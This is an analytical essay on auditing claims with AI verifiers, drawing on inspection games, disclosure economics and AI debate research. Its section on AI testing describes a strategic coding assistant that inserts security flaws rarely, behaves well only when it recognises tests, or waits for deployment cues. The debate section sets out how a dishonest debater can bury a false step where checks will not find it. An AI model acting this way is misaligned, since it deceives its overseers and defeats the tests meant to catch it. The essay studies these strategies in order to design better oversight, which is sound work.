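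Suppose the supplier has two plants and could gain 100 by cheating at the first and 300 at the second. With a penalty of 300, the buyer must check the first plant slightly more than 25% of the time and the second slightly more than 50%. One auditor who can visit one plant per shipment is enough. If there is a third plant like the second, the rates add up to more than 125%, and the buyer has to hire another auditor, raise the penalty or check one of the plants too rarely to deter cheating. Kim and colleagues suggest allocating reviewers of AI systems across fields such as coding, medicine and law in the same way. They acknowledge that the payoffs are hard to estimate in AI development. They also assume that the attacker knows the whole audit policy, which they consider unrealistic but cautious, since a policy that withstands such an attacker should withstand a less informed one.

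### The verifier's dilemma

A buyer that hires a firm to run the AI auditor also has to worry about whether the firm does the checks. The firm pays for the computing, so if it expects the supplier to be honest, it can save money by reporting "true" without opening the files. *It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) describes this problem in blockchains, where strangers check one another's computations for payment. If the system deters all cheating and checking costs money, a verifier does best to approve everything unread. But once verifiers stop checking, cheating becomes profitable.

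They prove that no payment scheme can make complete honesty by both sides an equilibrium when the verifier reports only "success" or "fail", an honest submission always passes, and checking costs something. If every submission is honest, "success" is always the right report, so a verifier can report it without checking, receive the same payments as a careful verifier, and save the cost of checking.

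A larger bounty for catching cheats can keep cheating low, but it can't eliminate it. If a check costs 5 and 5% of submissions are false, a bounty of 100 covers the cost. If 0.1% are false, the bounty has to be 5,000, and it grows without limit as cheating approaches zero. Penalties for approving a false submission have the same weakness, because when few submissions are false, a lazy verifier rarely approves one.

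One remedy is to plant errors. Suppose a trusted party inserts a false certificate into 10% of the files and pays the verifier 50 for each one it finds. The verifier then earns 5 per check on average, enough to cover its costs even if no supplier ever cheats. This removes the second condition of the theorem, since a verifier that reports "success" without reading the file is now sometimes wrong. The planted errors must look like real forgeries, or the verifier will search only for them.

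*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combines planted errors with random checks to verify that someone trained an AI model as claimed. Repeating the whole training run would double the cost, so the verifier repeats only a few stages, chosen at random. The trainer uses assigned random seeds so that anyone can reproduce each stage. The aim is only to make cheating unprofitable, which is easier than catching every instance. A trainer that skips more of the work saves more money but is more likely to fail a check. If the trainer deposits a stake, the amount of checking needed doesn't grow with the length of the run.

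The trusted execution environment offers another way around the theorem, which assumes that payment depends on what the verifier reports. This sealed processor can prove that the agreed auditing program ran on the files, so the buyer can pay for the work itself. The contract must then specify the model and how much computing it uses, because otherwise the firm can save money by running a smaller model that only skims the files.

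### Paying verifiers to agree

Planted errors work only if someone everyone trusts knows where the errors are and judges the verifier's reports. Without such a person, a system can use peer prediction, which has several verifiers examine the same file and pays each according to how its report compares with the others'.

Paying verifiers simply for agreeing fails, because verifiers that always report "clean" always agree. The payment has to depend on which result they agree on. Suppose 20% of files contain a planted error and checking a file costs 5. Two verifiers each receive 5 if both report "clean", receive 10 if both report an error, and pay 20 if they disagree. If the other verifier is honest and accurate, honest checking earns 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6, or 1 after the cost of checking. Always reporting "clean" earns 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 20 = 0, and always reporting an error loses 14.

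The mechanism in *It Takes Two* gives this kind of guarantee for more verifiers and noisy observations. As long as the others are honest, a verifier does best to report what it saw, honest work at least covers its cost, and a verifier that doesn't look can't expect a profit.

The guarantee depends on the other verifiers being honest. In the example, two verifiers that both report "clean" without looking earn 5 each, compared with 1 each if they work. The mechanism can tolerate some colluding or malicious verifiers, but not a general agreement to be lazy. It also assumes that verifiers' errors are independent once the truth about the file is fixed. This assumption is a serious problem for AI verifiers, because two copies of one model that are fooled by the same hidden instruction will agree on the wrong verdict and be paid for it. A buyer that uses peer prediction should therefore hire verifiers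 built on different models, though even those may share weaknesses.

### When the checker is a trained model

An AI auditor's incentives also come from its training, which rewards some behaviour and penalises other behaviour. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply the inspection game to two language models, a solver that answers questions and an auditor that decides whether to challenge the answers. The auditor receives a reward for catching a bad answer, pays a cost for each audit, and pays a further penalty for challenging a good answer. In equilibrium, the share of bad answers is

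(audit cost + false-alarm penalty) / (catch reward + false-alarm penalty).

Without a false-alarm penalty, this is c / b again. If an audit costs 5 and catching a bad answer earns 100, adding a false-alarm penalty of 10 raises the share of bad answers from 5% to about 14%. An auditor trained to avoid accusing honest suppliers will therefore let more violations through unless its reward for catching them also rises.

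As in the valve case, a heavier penalty on the solver leads the auditor to audit less. Agarwal and colleagues also note that the mixed equilibrium isn't generally stable when both models learn gradually, so training may not settle there. To address this, they use a controller that switches among eight sets of rewards during training and favours those that have recently produced good results for the user.

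An experiment tested this on a 7-billion-parameter coding model. The solver wrote a program or declined to answer, and the auditor tried to write a test that the program would fail. With changing rewards, the solver's share of wrong programs fell from 62% to 29%, while three comparison methods stayed at about 60%. On a separate benchmark, the share of wrong programs was 57% with changing rewards and 84% with a fixed reward. But part of the improvement came from the solver declining to answer more often, and on that benchmark it solved fewer problems overall than the model with the fixed reward. Each method was also trained only once. The experiment shows that the approach can work where running the code reveals whether it is correct, but there is no such test for a supplier's files.

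### Which rules a regulator can enforce

So far the supplier has had to accept whatever checks the buyer chose. But an AI company that needs a licence can decide whether to apply, and a regulator wants companies that break its rules not to apply. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, ask when a regulator can achieve this. In their model, a company pays an entry fee and chooses from a menu of licences. Each licence lets it earn an amount, up to a cap, that depends on how its system performs in tests. The regulator wants every non-compliant company to expect to earn no more than the fee, whichever licence it picks, and every compliant company to expect to earn more than the fee.

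The tests can be quite noisy. Suppose the fee is 15 and a company that passes earns 250. A non-compliant company will stay out if its chance of passing is at most 6%, and a compliant one will apply if its chance is higher than that.

However, some rules cannot be enforced this way with any test. Suppose a rule requires more than 80% accuracy in both coding and medicine. Model A scores 95% in coding and 70% in medicine, and model B scores the reverse, so both fail. A company that sends each question to A or B at random scores 82.5% in both fields and passes without improving either model.

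No licence can keep out both A and B but let the mixture in. If A would earn 14 on average from a licence and B 13, an equal mixture of the two would earn 13.5, which is also less than the fee of 15. A company with a single model that scores 82.5% in both fields produces the same test results as the mixture, so a licence that keeps out A and B also keeps out this company.

Singh and colleagues prove that a suitable menu exists if and only if the set of non-compliant test results is closed and convex. A closed set includes its boundary, and the set is convex if any random mixture of non-compliant results is also non-compliant. A minimum average score across both fields meets the condition, but a checklist usually doesn't, because companies can mix models that each fail a different item and get a result that passes.

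A regulator that wants to keep the checklist can treat all such mixtures as non-compliant. In the example, the two scores would then have to add up to more than 180, so a company with 82.5% in both fields would be excluded even though it meets the written rule. The average-score rule avoids this but accepts a model that is excellent at coding and poor at medicine, so the stricter rule is probably better for a medical product.

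The theorem applies to companies that know how their own systems perform, respond to expected profit, and sell the same system they submit for testing. It does not cover a company that can recognise a test and switch to a better model for it.

### Combining tests with penalties and commitments

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the AI being tested behaves strategically. Its example is an AI coding assistant that may want to insert security flaws. The developer runs 1,000 tests, releases the assistant only if it finds no flaw, and then uses it 10,000 times. If a bad assistant inserted flaws in a fixed 1% of tasks, it would have less than one chance in 20,000 of passing.

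A strategic assistant would do better. If it can't tell tests from real use, and gains nothing from being released unless it can insert flaws, its best plan is to insert one in about every 1,000 tasks. It then has a 37% chance of passing and inserts about ten flaws after release. The tests will probably catch it, and they keep its flaw rate low even if they don't. If it can recognise tests, it behaves perfectly in all of them and the developer learns nothing about its later conduct. If some real tasks contain clues that never appear in tests, it can wait for those clues without having to recognise every test, and running more tests won't help. Planted errors have the same weakness if a verifier can tell them from real ones.

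The tests deter the assistant only because the developer is committed to withholding it after a failure. The valve contract also works best when the buyer combines checks with commitments and penalties. With G = 100,000, b = 100,000 and perfect checks, the results are as follows:

| Arrangement | Shipments in violation | Buyer's average cost per shipment |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 checks, $300,000 penalty, no commitment | 5% | $5,000 |
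| $5,000 checks, commitment, no penalty | 0% | $5,000 |
| $5,000 checks, commitment, $300,000 penalty | 0% | $1,300 |
| $500 checks, commitment, $900,000 penalty | 0% | $55 |

The buyer has to check every shipment if there is no penalty. Violations would rarely come to light without checks, so the penalty would have to be larger than many suppliers could pay.

All of these figures assume that the buyer can recognise a violation. Kovařík and colleagues also consider an assistant that can do harm in a way the tester can't distinguish from good behaviour. No amount of testing gives this assistant a reason to behave well. A supplier that leaves damaging repair tickets out of its files is in a similar position if the auditor sees only a complete-looking set of genuine records.

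## Theory: withheld evidence and restricted access

If the buyer knows that certain repair tickets should exist, it can draw a conclusion from their absence, even if every file the auditor received is genuine. Under some conditions, this inference is enough to make suppliers hand over everything, even without a penalty for withholding.

### Unravelling

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the argument in 1981. They considered a salesperson who can keep quiet about a product but can't misreport it. In the valve example, suppose the supplier properly tested some share of its batches. The buyer starts out thinking that every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely, and it will pay $1,000,000 multiplied by its estimate of the share. The supplier can let the AI auditor read its test logs and report the true share, or it can refuse. The argument needs five assumptions:

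- The supplier has the logs, and the buyer knows this.
- The supplier can hold logs back but can't forge them.
- Showing the logs costs nothing.
- Every supplier wants the buyer's estimate to be as high as possible.
- The buyer notices when logs are missing and draws the right conclusion.

If every supplier refused, the buyer would estimate 50% and pay $500,000. A supplier that tested more than half its batches would then earn more by showing its logs. Once those suppliers do, the buyer knows that the ones still refusing tested between 0 and 50%, so it estimates 25% and pays $250,000. Suppliers that tested more than 25% now prefer to show their logs, and the payment to those that refuse halves again. After ten rounds it is below $500. The rounds don't have to take place, because both sides can work through the argument in advance. In the end, only a supplier that tested nothing has no reason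 to show its logs.

Economists call this unravelling. When all five assumptions hold, full disclosure is stable, and the buyer doesn't have to catch or punish anyone. The second assumption depends on the penalties and bonds that deter forgery, so unravelling can supplement those measures but not replace them.

### When the records may not exist

Ronald Dye dropped the first assumption in 1985. In his model the claimant may have no evidence, and the relying party can't tell whether a claimant who shows nothing has no evidence or is hiding it. Suppose that with probability p the supplier has no logs, for a reason unrelated to how well it tested its valves, such as a server failure. Suppliers with good logs will still show them, but those with bad logs can now pretend to have none.

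Let t be the share at which a supplier with logs is indifferent between showing them and staying silent. The silent group then has two parts. A fraction p of all suppliers have no logs, and on average they tested half their batches. A fraction (1 − p)t have logs but hide them, and on average they tested t/2. The buyer's estimate for a silent supplier is the average over both parts, and at the point of indifference it equals t:

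t = [p × 1/2 + (1 − p)t × t/2] / [p + (1 − p)t].

Multiplying out gives

(1 − p)t² + 2pt − p = 0,

and the positive solution is

t = (√p − p) / (1 − p) = √p / (1 + √p).

If p = 0.25, then √p is 0.5 and t is 0.5/1.5, or one third. If p = 0.01, then √p is 0.1 and t is 0.1/1.1, or one eleventh. The share of all suppliers that stay silent is also √p, as is the share of silent suppliers that truly have no logs.

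| Suppliers without logs | Suppliers with logs hide them below | Suppliers that stay silent | Silent suppliers that truly have no logs | Payment for silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 33% | 50% | 50% | $333,000 |
| 4% | 17% | 20% | 20% | $167,000 |
| 1% | 9% | 10% | 10% | $91,000 |

Duties to keep records matter because suppliers without logs provide cover for suppliers that hide theirs. When a quarter of suppliers have no logs, another quarter hide theirs. If a contract or a law makes missing logs rare, most of that cover disappears. But the share of silent suppliers falls only with the square root of the share without logs, so to halve the share that stay silent, the buyer has to cut the share without logs to a quarter of its current level.

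When other suppliers hide bad logs, honest suppliers without logs lose money. They tested half their batches on average, so the buyer would pay them $500,000 each if it could recognise them. Instead they receive $333,000 when p is 25% and only $91,000 when p is 1%. Better record-keeping therefore means that fewer honest suppliers lose money, but each loses more. Their total loss equals the total gain of the suppliers that hide bad logs.

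Dye's model treats a supplier that destroys its logs the same as one that hides them. Under a duty to keep records, the two cases differ if missing logs are themselves a breach, because the buyer can then penalise the supplier without knowing what the logs contained.

### Disclosure costs and credulous buyers

Some suppliers also stay silent when disclosure costs money. Suppose again that every supplier has logs, but showing them costs a fraction c of the $1,000,000. Suppliers that tested less than a fraction t of their batches stay silent, and the buyer's estimate for them is t/2. A supplier at the boundary gets t − c by disclosing and t/2 by staying silent, so it is indifferent when t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c. If the supplier must pay $30,000 for a human audit, suppliers that tested less than 6% of their batches refuse. If the audit would also expose trade secrets worth $70,000, the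 boundary rises to 20%. An AI auditor that costs $500 and reveals nothing else would lower it to 0.1%.

The effects of missing logs and disclosure costs add up. If a quarter of suppliers have no logs and disclosure costs $100,000, the boundary is about 44%, compared with 33% when disclosure is free.

The fifth assumption can fail as well. Suppose a share k of buyers don't notice that the logs are missing and pay $500,000 anyway, while the rest draw the right conclusion. If suppliers can't tell these buyers apart, the boundary satisfies

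t = k × 1/2 + (1 − k) × t/2, so t = k / (1 + k).

If 10% of buyers are credulous, suppliers below 9% stay silent, and if 25% are, suppliers below 20% do. A sceptical buyer who isn't told that anything is missing is no better off than a credulous one, so the same formula applies to a single buyer with an unreliable auditor, where k is the chance that the auditor fails to mention the missing logs.

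### Yes-or-no decisions

In the examples so far, the payment rises smoothly with the buyer's estimate, so every supplier gains from looking slightly better. But many relying parties only accept or reject. *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games* (Jiang, 2020) shows that disclosure can fail badly in that case. Its example is the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of new aircraft, which relies on manufacturers' test results. Boeing failed to tell the agency about a design change to MCAS, the flight-control software behind two fatal crashes of the 737 MAX.

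In Jiang's example, half of all designs are good. A manufacturer with a bad design has damaging test results two-thirds of the time and can hide them, while a manufacturer with a good design never has any. The regulator wants to approve a design only if it is at least two-thirds likely to be good.

If every manufacturer disclosed its damaging results, a design with none disclosed would be 75% likely to be good, and the regulator would approve it. But every manufacturer with damaging results would then hide them to get approval, and a design with none disclosed would be only 50% likely to be good. The regulator can approve such designs only if at most a quarter of the manufacturers with damaging results hide them. Since all of them would hide their results if the regulator approved these designs, it rejects every design in every equilibrium, including the good ones.

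Once rejection is certain, a manufacturer gains nothing by hiding or disclosing damaging results, so its choice depends on small details. Jiang finds that a manufacturer with a tiny preference for honesty hides these results one time in four, but always hides them if it is instead slightly unsure how strict the regulator is.

A penalty for hiding test results can make this market work. If the expected penalty is worth more than an approval, every manufacturer discloses its results, and the regulator can approve every design that comes without damaging ones. A smaller penalty does much less. If it is worth 30% of an approval, the same algebra shows that a quarter of manufacturers with damaging results still hide them. The regulator then approves only 30% of the designs that come without damaging results, and on average gains nothing from those approvals. An AI verifier that returns "true"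 or "false" is often used for a decision like this, so its buyer probably can't rely on unravelling alone.

### Adverse inference and the value of commitment

An adverse inference is a presumption that missing evidence is unfavourable to the party that should have supplied it. The buyer in Dye's model already draws one when it lowers its estimate for a silent supplier from 50% to 33%. The contract could also fix a rule in advance, which could be harsher or softer than the buyer's own inference.

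Suppose the buyer commits to treating every silent supplier as if it had tested a share t of its batches. Suppliers with worse logs than that will hide them. The average square of the buyer's error is then

p[1/12 + (1/2 − t)²] + (1 − p)t³/3.

The part multiplied by p comes from suppliers without logs, whose shares have a variance of 1/12 around an average of 1/2. The rest comes from suppliers that hide their logs. Setting the derivative with respect to t to zero gives (1 − p)t² + 2pt − p = 0, the same equation as before. So the best rule the buyer could commit to is the estimate it would have made without committing.

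| Estimate for a silent supplier | Who hides logs | Typical error if 25% have no logs | Typical error if 1% have no logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, no adverse inference | those below 50% | 23 points | 21 points |
| Dye's threshold (33% or 9%) | those below the threshold | 19 points | 5.2 points |
| 0%, presume the worst | nobody | 29 points | 5.8 points |

The typical error is the square root of the average squared error, in percentage points. Presuming the worst makes everyone with logs disclose them, but it treats every supplier without logs as if it had tested nothing. When a quarter of suppliers have no logs, this rule is less accurate than drawing no inference. When only 1% have none, it is almost as accurate as the best rule and simpler to write into a contract. However, an average supplier whose server failed still gets nothing instead of $500,000.

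Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017), in *Evidence Games*, prove that this match between the best rule and the uncommitted estimate holds generally under certain conditions. The claimant can withhold evidence but can't forge it, it can always show everything it has, and every claimant wants the highest reward. The relying party has an ideal reward for each claimant and does worse the further the actual reward is from that ideal. To get a supplier to reveal bad logs, the buyer would have to pay at least as much for bad logs as for silence. But the buyer wants to see bad logs in order to pay less for them, so it isn't worth paying the supplier to reveal them.

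Hart and colleagues apply their result to the right to silence, which in the United States prevents judges and juries from holding silence against a defendant. Since the best rule uses the same inferences as the equilibrium, they argue that the law should let courts draw adverse inferences from silence rather than commit them to ignoring it. The argument is sound as far as accuracy is concerned, but the model omits other reasons to protect silence, such as preventing the police from coercing suspects.

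Their theorem also requires claimants to lean towards the truth. A claimant must reveal all its evidence when it gains nothing by hiding any, and the relying party must take unexpected evidence at face value. Without this condition, all claimants may stay silent because the relying party would ignore or distrust any evidence they showed. Jiang shows that in yes-or-no decisions, such as the aircraft example, there may be no equilibrium that meets this condition.

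Earlier work established parts of this result. In 1986, Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed when a designer can limit the search to rules under which claimants reveal everything. This requires that each claimant can show all its evidence, and that if claimant A can pass for B and B can pass for C, then A can pass for C. Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein (2004, 2006) studied accept-or-reject decisions with fewer restrictions on the evidence. They showed that the best rule the relying party could commit to is also an equilibrium when it cannot commit. Other equilibria may be worse, so the relying party might still want to announce which one it intends to follow.

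*Mechanisms with Evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2019) extends the result to several claimants. It also allows some claimants to want the opposite of what others want, as when some employees want a job and others hope to avoid it. In the best mechanism, each claimant does best by revealing everything, whatever the others do, and the relying party doesn't need to randomise.

When suppliers compete for one contract, this solution has the awkward effect of favoring the one with the less reliable archive. Suppose supplier A has a 25% chance of having no logs and supplier B a 1% chance. If both stay silent, the buyer estimates A's share at 33% and B's at 9%, so A wins. B can win only by proving a share above 33% and above any share A proves. A buyer can avoid this by holding both suppliers to the same record-keeping standard well before it asks for bids.

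#### When commitment does help

Commitment regains its value if one of the theorem's conditions fails, for example if the relying party must pay to check evidence, as in the inspection game. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman studied this case in 2014, with a buyer that can pay to learn the truth about any supplier. The best rule resembles the one for competing suppliers. A favoured supplier wins unless a rival reports a value that, minus the cost of checking it, exceeds a threshold. The buyer checks the highest such report before awarding the contract. In their 2019 paper, Ben-Porath and colleagues caution that the buyer may need commitment here, unlike when evidence is free to read, because it is again tempted to skip the check once suppliers are honest.

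The theorem also fails when the claimant can show only a limited amount of evidence. Hart and colleagues give an example with three equally common types worth 0, 1 and 3. In the valve contract, this could happen if the auditor reads only a few files, so that a supplier worth 3 can't show its full record and has to present itself as a 0 or a 1. The best rule pays 2 for evidence of a 1 (the average of 1 and 3) and nothing for evidence of a 0. But the parties can also settle into a worse equilibrium, in which suppliers worth 3 present themselves as 0s and the buyer pays 1.5 for evidence of a 0 but only 1 for evidence of a 1. The buyer can rule this out by committing to the best rule in advance.

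Claimants may also have different aims. In another example, a professor with no evidence is worth a salary of 60 and one with negative evidence is worth 30. The professor with negative evidence wants a salary close to 50, because a higher one would bring unwelcome duties. Without commitment, this professor hides the evidence and the dean pays both 45. If the dean commits to paying 70 for no evidence and 30 for negative evidence, hiding no longer helps, because 70 and 30 are equally far from 50. The dean then overpays the professor with no evidence by 10, instead of underpaying that professor by 15 and overpaying the other by 15. This requires commitment because the dean would later prefer to cut the 70 to 60.

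All these models also treat the chance of missing records as fixed, but a rule can change it. Suppose 25% of suppliers have no logs, and a supplier doesn't yet know how well its plants will perform. Keeping logs is worth about $222,000 to that supplier if the buyer uses Dye's threshold, and $500,000 if the buyer presumes the worst. If the harsher rule led suppliers to invest in better archives and cut the share without logs from 25% to 1%, the buyer's typical error would fall from 19 points to about 6. The rule can have this effect only if suppliers know it before they decide how to store their logs, so introducing it during a dispute is too late.

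### Requests, sealed records and access statements

An adverse inference leaves the choice of evidence to the claimant, but the auditor could choose instead. Suppose the supplier has ten monthly files, three of which show skipped tests. Asked to pick three files, the supplier will show only clean ones, whereas an auditor picking three at random has a 71% chance of seeing at least one bad file, or 92% with five. The auditor can also follow up on what it reads. For example, if it finds a May purchase order for replacement seals, it can ask for the matching repair ticket.

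A specific request also forces the supplier to produce the July file or explain why it can't, and a false explanation would be a provable lie. But an honest supplier that has lost its July file may still be asked for it. If the auditor picks three files out of ten, this happens 30% of the time. The contract should therefore accept substitutes, such as electricity bills for the test rig or logs held by the maker of the testing equipment. It should also cap the number of requests, since a buyer could otherwise use them to exhaust a small supplier or learn its secrets.

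A supplier that knows which files the auditor wants can still claim to have lost them. To prevent this, the supplier can commit to its full record before the auditor chooses a sample. It lists every test log that should exist, marks the missing ones, and sends the buyer a cryptographic fingerprint of the rest (a short code that changes if anyone alters a file). The supplier then can't swap a file unnoticed after it sees the request, and it has to declare missing files before it knows which files the auditor will choose.

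Dye's problem is also less serious when there are many small records. If honest suppliers lose 1% of their logs independently, one with 1,000 logs will lose about ten, and the chance that it loses more than 20 is less than 1 in 500. A supplier that leaves out 100 bad logs will therefore be obvious. But losses aren't always independent. A flood can destroy a whole archive and make an honest supplier look like a cheat. Firms that never kept an organised list will spend the most on this method, since they have to build one first. The fingerprint also doesn't cover logs that the supplier never listed, so the buyer has to compare the list with something the supplier doesn't control, such as the batch numbers on delivered valves.

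Finally, the auditor can state in the verdict how good its access was, as in Forethought's sketch of confidential monitoring. In Dye's model, this helps by separating silent suppliers with a confirmed innocent reason from the rest. Suppose 25% of suppliers have no logs, and the auditor can confirm an innocent reason for half of these, perhaps from an insurer's report on a fire. The buyer then estimates 50% for the confirmed cases. Only one in seven of the remaining suppliers has no logs, so the estimate for unexplained silence drops from 33% to about 27%, and fewer suppliers hide their logs. Honest suppliers without logs gain $167,000 each if the auditor can confirm the reason and lose about $59,000 each if it can't.

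The statement needs to distinguish "the supplier refused", "the supplier says the file doesn't exist" and "the auditor confirmed that the file doesn't exist". A single verdict of "unsure" would not show which of the three applies.

### True but unrepresentative claims

A claimant can also restrict access by choosing what the verifier checks. For example, a supplier with five plants might ask the auditor to confirm that plant 3 tested every batch last year. The buyer may learn almost nothing from the verdict, even if the claim is true and the auditor has full access to plant 3.

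Suppose each plant of a careful supplier complies with probability 90%, and each plant of a careless one with probability 50%. A careless supplier then has a 97% chance of having at least one compliant plant to put forward, and a careful supplier almost always has one. If the buyer initially thought the two kinds of supplier were equally common, the verified claim should raise its confidence that the supplier is careful from 50% to only 51%. If the buyer had picked the plant, the same verdict would have raised it to 64%.

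If a supplier with five plants makes a claim about only one, a sceptical buyer who knows about all five can treat this as silence about the other four. Under the assumptions of unravelling, the buyer should conclude that those four failed. That works only if the buyer knows what the supplier could have claimed. An AI company that advertises a score on one benchmark (a standard set of test questions) may have run 50 others, and outsiders can't count them. Even an honestly reported score can mislead a customer who wants to know how the system will behave in a hospital. *Validating Claims About AI*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), warns that benchmark performance does not always equal reliable performance in the real world.

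The natural remedy is for the relying party to write the claim before the results exist. In the valve contract, the claim would cover all plants and the whole year. But an honest supplier that has good records for one plant and lost the others in a fire could then get no credit for what it can prove. To address this, the auditor could report on the full claim and then list the narrower claims that the evidence supports, provided the buyer sees both.

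### Can verifiability weaken accountability?

Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) argue in *Don't Trust the Process* that attempts to make AI companies' claims verifiable can backfire. Companies may be tempted to overstate how well their systems perform or how responsibly they develop them, and they often restrict outside access, citing trade secrecy, privacy or security. Researchers have responded with cryptographic and statistical methods that verify specific claims despite these restrictions. Paris and colleagues argue that these methods use poorly examined assumptions to turn complex governance problems into computational ones. They believe the resulting errors leave loopholes for dishonest companies and lead the public to trust the process too much.

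The plant example supports part of this, since a buyer could learn almost nothing from a flawless cryptographic proof that plant 3 tested every batch. Singh and colleagues prove that a similar loophole exists in a regulator's checklist, which a company could pass by mixing two failing models. Knowledge at Wharton's *When AI Transparency Backfires* describes "interpretability arbitrage", in which the output of tools that explain an AI model satisfies regulators while its decisions stay the same. This is only indirect support because it concerns explanations rather than proofs.

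However, an uninformative proof isn't enough to show that verification weakens accountability. If nothing else changes, a buyer that understands how the supplier chose the claim can give the verdict little weight and be no worse off than before.

The word "verified" may make people less sceptical. If it raised the share of credulous buyers from 10% to 25% in the earlier formula, the boundary below which suppliers stay silent would rise from 9% to 20%. Whether the label has this effect needs to be tested empirically, and the answer may well differ between a consumer and a regulator with technical staff.

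A narrow proof could instead replace a broader inspection. If the buyer visits one plant chosen at random, a careless supplier passes half the time. That rises to 97% if the buyer instead accepts a proof about a plant the supplier chooses. Replacement seems the more serious danger, because a company has an obvious motive to offer the proof as a reason to refuse the visit, and the proof may be cheaper for both sides.

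The argument is much weaker where the alternative is no inspection. A state that would never admit foreign inspectors to a data centre might accept a sealed auditor that answers only a narrow question, and a correct answer is usually better than an unchecked promise. Even then, the other side should help choose the question and keep any access rights it already has.

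## Theory: obfuscated evidence and rules that reward clarity

A supplier can mislead an auditor without falsifying or withholding any file, if the files are hard enough to follow. Suppose a test log records that a batch of valves held 103 bar, but a calibration report among the purchasing department's papers shows that the gauge read 6 bar too high that month. The valves really held 97 bar, which is below the 100 bar the contract requires.

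Penalties work badly here because honest firms also file calibration reports in odd places. Suppose the contract fined any supplier with very disorderly files, and the rule caught 30% of the suppliers that scattered their files on purpose and 20% of the honest ones. If obfuscation brings an expected gain of $600,000, the fine must be at least 600,000 / (0.3 − 0.2) = $6,000,000 to deter it, and an honest supplier would lose an average of $1,200,000 per check. If the rule flagged both groups equally often, no fine would deter anyone. An email ordering staff to scatter the reports would prove intent, but a careful supplier won't write one. Making obfuscation unprofitable without having to prove it is usually more promising.

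### One fact among 100,000 documents

Suppose the archive holds 100,000 documents, and one is an email admitting that a plant skipped its tests. A human team that reads 5,000 documents at random misses the email 95% of the time. An AI auditor that reads all 100,000 will find it if its meaning is clear from the text alone, so hiding evidence among many documents largely fails when an auditor can afford to read them all.

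The gauge problem is harder because it appears only when someone compares the log with the calibration report, and 100,000 documents form about five billion pairs. Suppose the auditor can consider 2,000 documents at once and reading the whole archive once costs $500. If it reads the archive in 50 batches of 2,000, these two documents have only a 2% chance of landing in the same batch. To see every pair together, it could split the archive into 100 batches of 1,000 and read each batch alongside every other. That means reading each document 99 times for about $50,000, more than the $30,000 human audit. For a fact spread over three documents, the same method costs about $5.5 million, and in either case the auditor could still miss the connection.

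Using an index takes far less work. If every log and calibration report gives the gauge's serial number and the date, the auditor can read the documents once, copy these details into a table and sort it to match the entries. To hide the connection, the supplier has to make the entries hard to match, for example by calling the gauge "north rig" in the logs and using its serial number only in the calibration report.

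### The obfuscated arguments problem

Arguments can hide a flaw in much the same way. In AI debate, two AI systems argue before a weaker judge and break a disputed claim into smaller ones until the judge can check one directly. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), tried this with human debaters on physics questions and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate.

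In their recipe, a debater defends a false claim F by picking a statement A that has about a 50% chance of being true, then asserting both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, but nobody knows which. The debater then splits each in the same way, using new statements. After ten rounds the argument has 1,024 steps, exactly one of them false, and an opponent who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding it.

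Something similar could happen with the valves. Suppose the supplier's AI and the buyer's AI both have warranty returns showing that some valves failed below 100 bar, so a claim of full compliance is false. The supplier's AI splits the claim into entries by plant, month and gauge. If neither AI can tell which entry is wrong, the buyer's AI can only give each one a small chance of being false.

The judge can't just reject long arguments, because honest ones can look the same. One honest argument that Barnes and Christiano drew up had about 30 steps when less than half of it was written out. If each of 30 steps is independently 99% likely to be true, the chance that all are true is only 74%. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only when a random search would probably find a flaw if the argument were wrong. That requires the argument to be small, or robust enough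 to fail only if many of its steps are false.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate in which the opponent doesn't have to locate the flaw. A prover splits its claim into subclaims, and an estimator states how likely each one is to be true. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right. It then splits that subclaim in the next round, and after the last round a human judges the remaining claim. The prover's reward is proportional to the estimator's error, and is positive if the prover named the right direction and negative if it named the wrong one. Rewards and penalties grow each round, so an honest prover that eventually exposes a false estimate recovers its earlier losses.

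A dishonest prover gains little from a false subclaim it can't identify. Suppose it offers four subclaims, and neither side knows which one is false. The estimator gives each a 75% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true one, so the estimate is off by only 25 percentage points, and by about 6 if the prover does the same in the next round.

Under the main theorem, an honest prover can guarantee itself an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of rounds and ρ measures how sensitive its argument is to errors. For any prover strategy, some estimator can limit the average payoff to that amount multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly, plus a small error. If the prover commits to a strategy before the estimator responds, it therefore does best by answering nearly every question correctly.

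The guarantee for honest provers holds only if they know the answers to all their subclaims and their argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing. For example, suppose the claim is that most studies find that a drug works, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supportive studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies support the drug, one mistake among those 50 overturns the claim, so ρ is 50.

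By this measure, the valve contract's testing clause is very unstable. With 1,000 batches, a single skipped test makes "we tested every batch" false, so ρ is 1,000. Finding one false entry with 95% confidence takes 950 random checks. If the contract instead requires tests on 950 batches and the supplier claims 990, a supplier in breach must have made at least 41 false entries, and about 70 checks will find one of them with the same confidence. The buyer has to tolerate up to 50 skipped tests, but it can enforce the clause with far fewer checks.

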